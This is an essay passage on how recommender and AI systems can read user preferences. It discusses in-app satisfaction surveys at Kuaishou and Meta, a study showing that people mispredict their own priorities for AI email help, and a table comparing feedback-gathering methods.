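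The Chinese video app Kuaishou gets even fewer answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of people respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. To keep clicks and watch time from outweighing these answers, the engineers gave the survey its own small set of parameters within the ranking model. They report that the system improved satisfaction measures in live tests, and the app now uses it.

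Kuaishou asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and offers "Uncertain" as a third answer so that people don't have to guess. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so people never rate the videos they skip immediately, which probably include many of those they like least. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this gap by surveying people about skipped videos too.

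Testing whether a survey has worked is hard. The Kuaishou team checked its questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers also watched and liked videos more than average. This is reassuring, but a survey is most valuable where it disagrees with behaviour. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) proposes a correction for bias in the satisfaction labels themselves. Adding it to the questionnaire system improved every measure in a live test, but those measures were retention, watch time, likes and similar behaviour, the same signals that surveys were supposed to improve on.

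Surveys reach people whose behaviour reveals little. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), by the team behind the news recommender POPROX, describes surveys as a valuable source of information about "passive" users. The team is looking into whether it needs to reward people for answering. Both Meta teams give extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. This corrects for recorded differences, such as age or activity, but it would not correct for annoyed people answering more often than contented people of the same age and activity.

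Accommodation can also affect survey answers. Someone who has never had a short answer may honestly say that she is satisfied with a medium one. A company would learn more by asking whether she would have preferred two sentences, because it can ask about options that don't exist yet. But then it has to trust her prediction about something she hasn't tried.

### When choices predict better than stated priorities

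People can be poor judges of what drives their own choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 office workers when they would want an AI to draft an email for them. The researchers used GPT-5 to generate 16 imaginary situations, which varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Each participant saw 15 pairs and picked the email they would rather have help with, giving 750 comparisons. Afterwards, participants ranked the four factors by importance.

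On average, participants ranked urgency first, but it had almost no relationship with their choices. Effort had the strongest. The researchers then tried to predict the choices with three simple scoring rules:

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights based on stated priorities | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
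| Weights based on choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Asking people for their priorities was therefore worse than treating every factor as equally important, which is a warning for companies that rely on settings pages and questionnaires. Participants' explanations also changed over time. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end, which suggests that companies should ask for reasons while people are choosing.

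However, the accuracy gap is small, at 3.6 percentage points, or 27 of 750 comparisons. The test also favoured the weights based on choices. These weights appear to come from the same 750 comparisons they then predicted, which would inflate their score. The rule based on stated priorities gave urgency a third more weight than effort, although their average ranks were nearly tied, at 2.06 and 2.18.

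Lai and colleagues recommend that systems learn from behaviour such as which suggestions users accept, but their experiment didn't test this. Participants chose between two fully described cases, so the researchers knew what the options were, and nobody had to settle for a poor draft because a better one was missing. Choosing between emails at a researcher's request is also a deliberate judgement, which makes it explicit feedback. The study therefore shows that people express their wishes better by choosing between concrete cases than by ranking abstract reasons, but it isn't evidence that clicks in an ordinary log reflect those wishes more accurately than surveys do.

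### Which method suits which problem

| Method | Misreading it addresses | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering new options at random | Missing options | Some worse answers | Engineers have thought of the option and users notice it |
| "None of these" | Missing options, even unknown ones | Extra effort for users | Users expect something better if they press it |
| Easier inspection | Options that take effort to examine | Redesigning the page | A longer look still indicates interest |
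| Rewording questions or training people | Answers that don't fit the learner's formula | Time and fatigue | A closer fit leads to a better reward |
| Anchor signal | Clicks that can mean several things | Random recommendations and a model of users' habits | The anchor reliably shows whether people value an item |
| Return visits | Short-lived impulse | Long waits and a great deal of data | Impulse fades faster than usefulness, and people can stay away |
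| Surveys about single items | Impulse, misleading headlines and silent users | Interruptions and few replies | Weighting makes up for those who don't answer |
| Choices between described cases | Mistaken accounts of one's own priorities | Participants' time | People would choose the same way in real life |

None of these methods is designed to stop strategic behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them. Someone who skips a favourite song to keep her mix varied could also say in a survey that she didn't enjoy it.

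The methods can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A chatbot company could learn from a "none of these" option with a text box that people want two-sentence answers. It could then offer such answers to a random group of users and see how many choose them. The text box would reveal an option the engineers hadn't considered, and the trial would test whether people want it as much as they say. To find out whether some users pick medium answers out of habit, the company could give some of them short answers for a few weeks before letting them choose.
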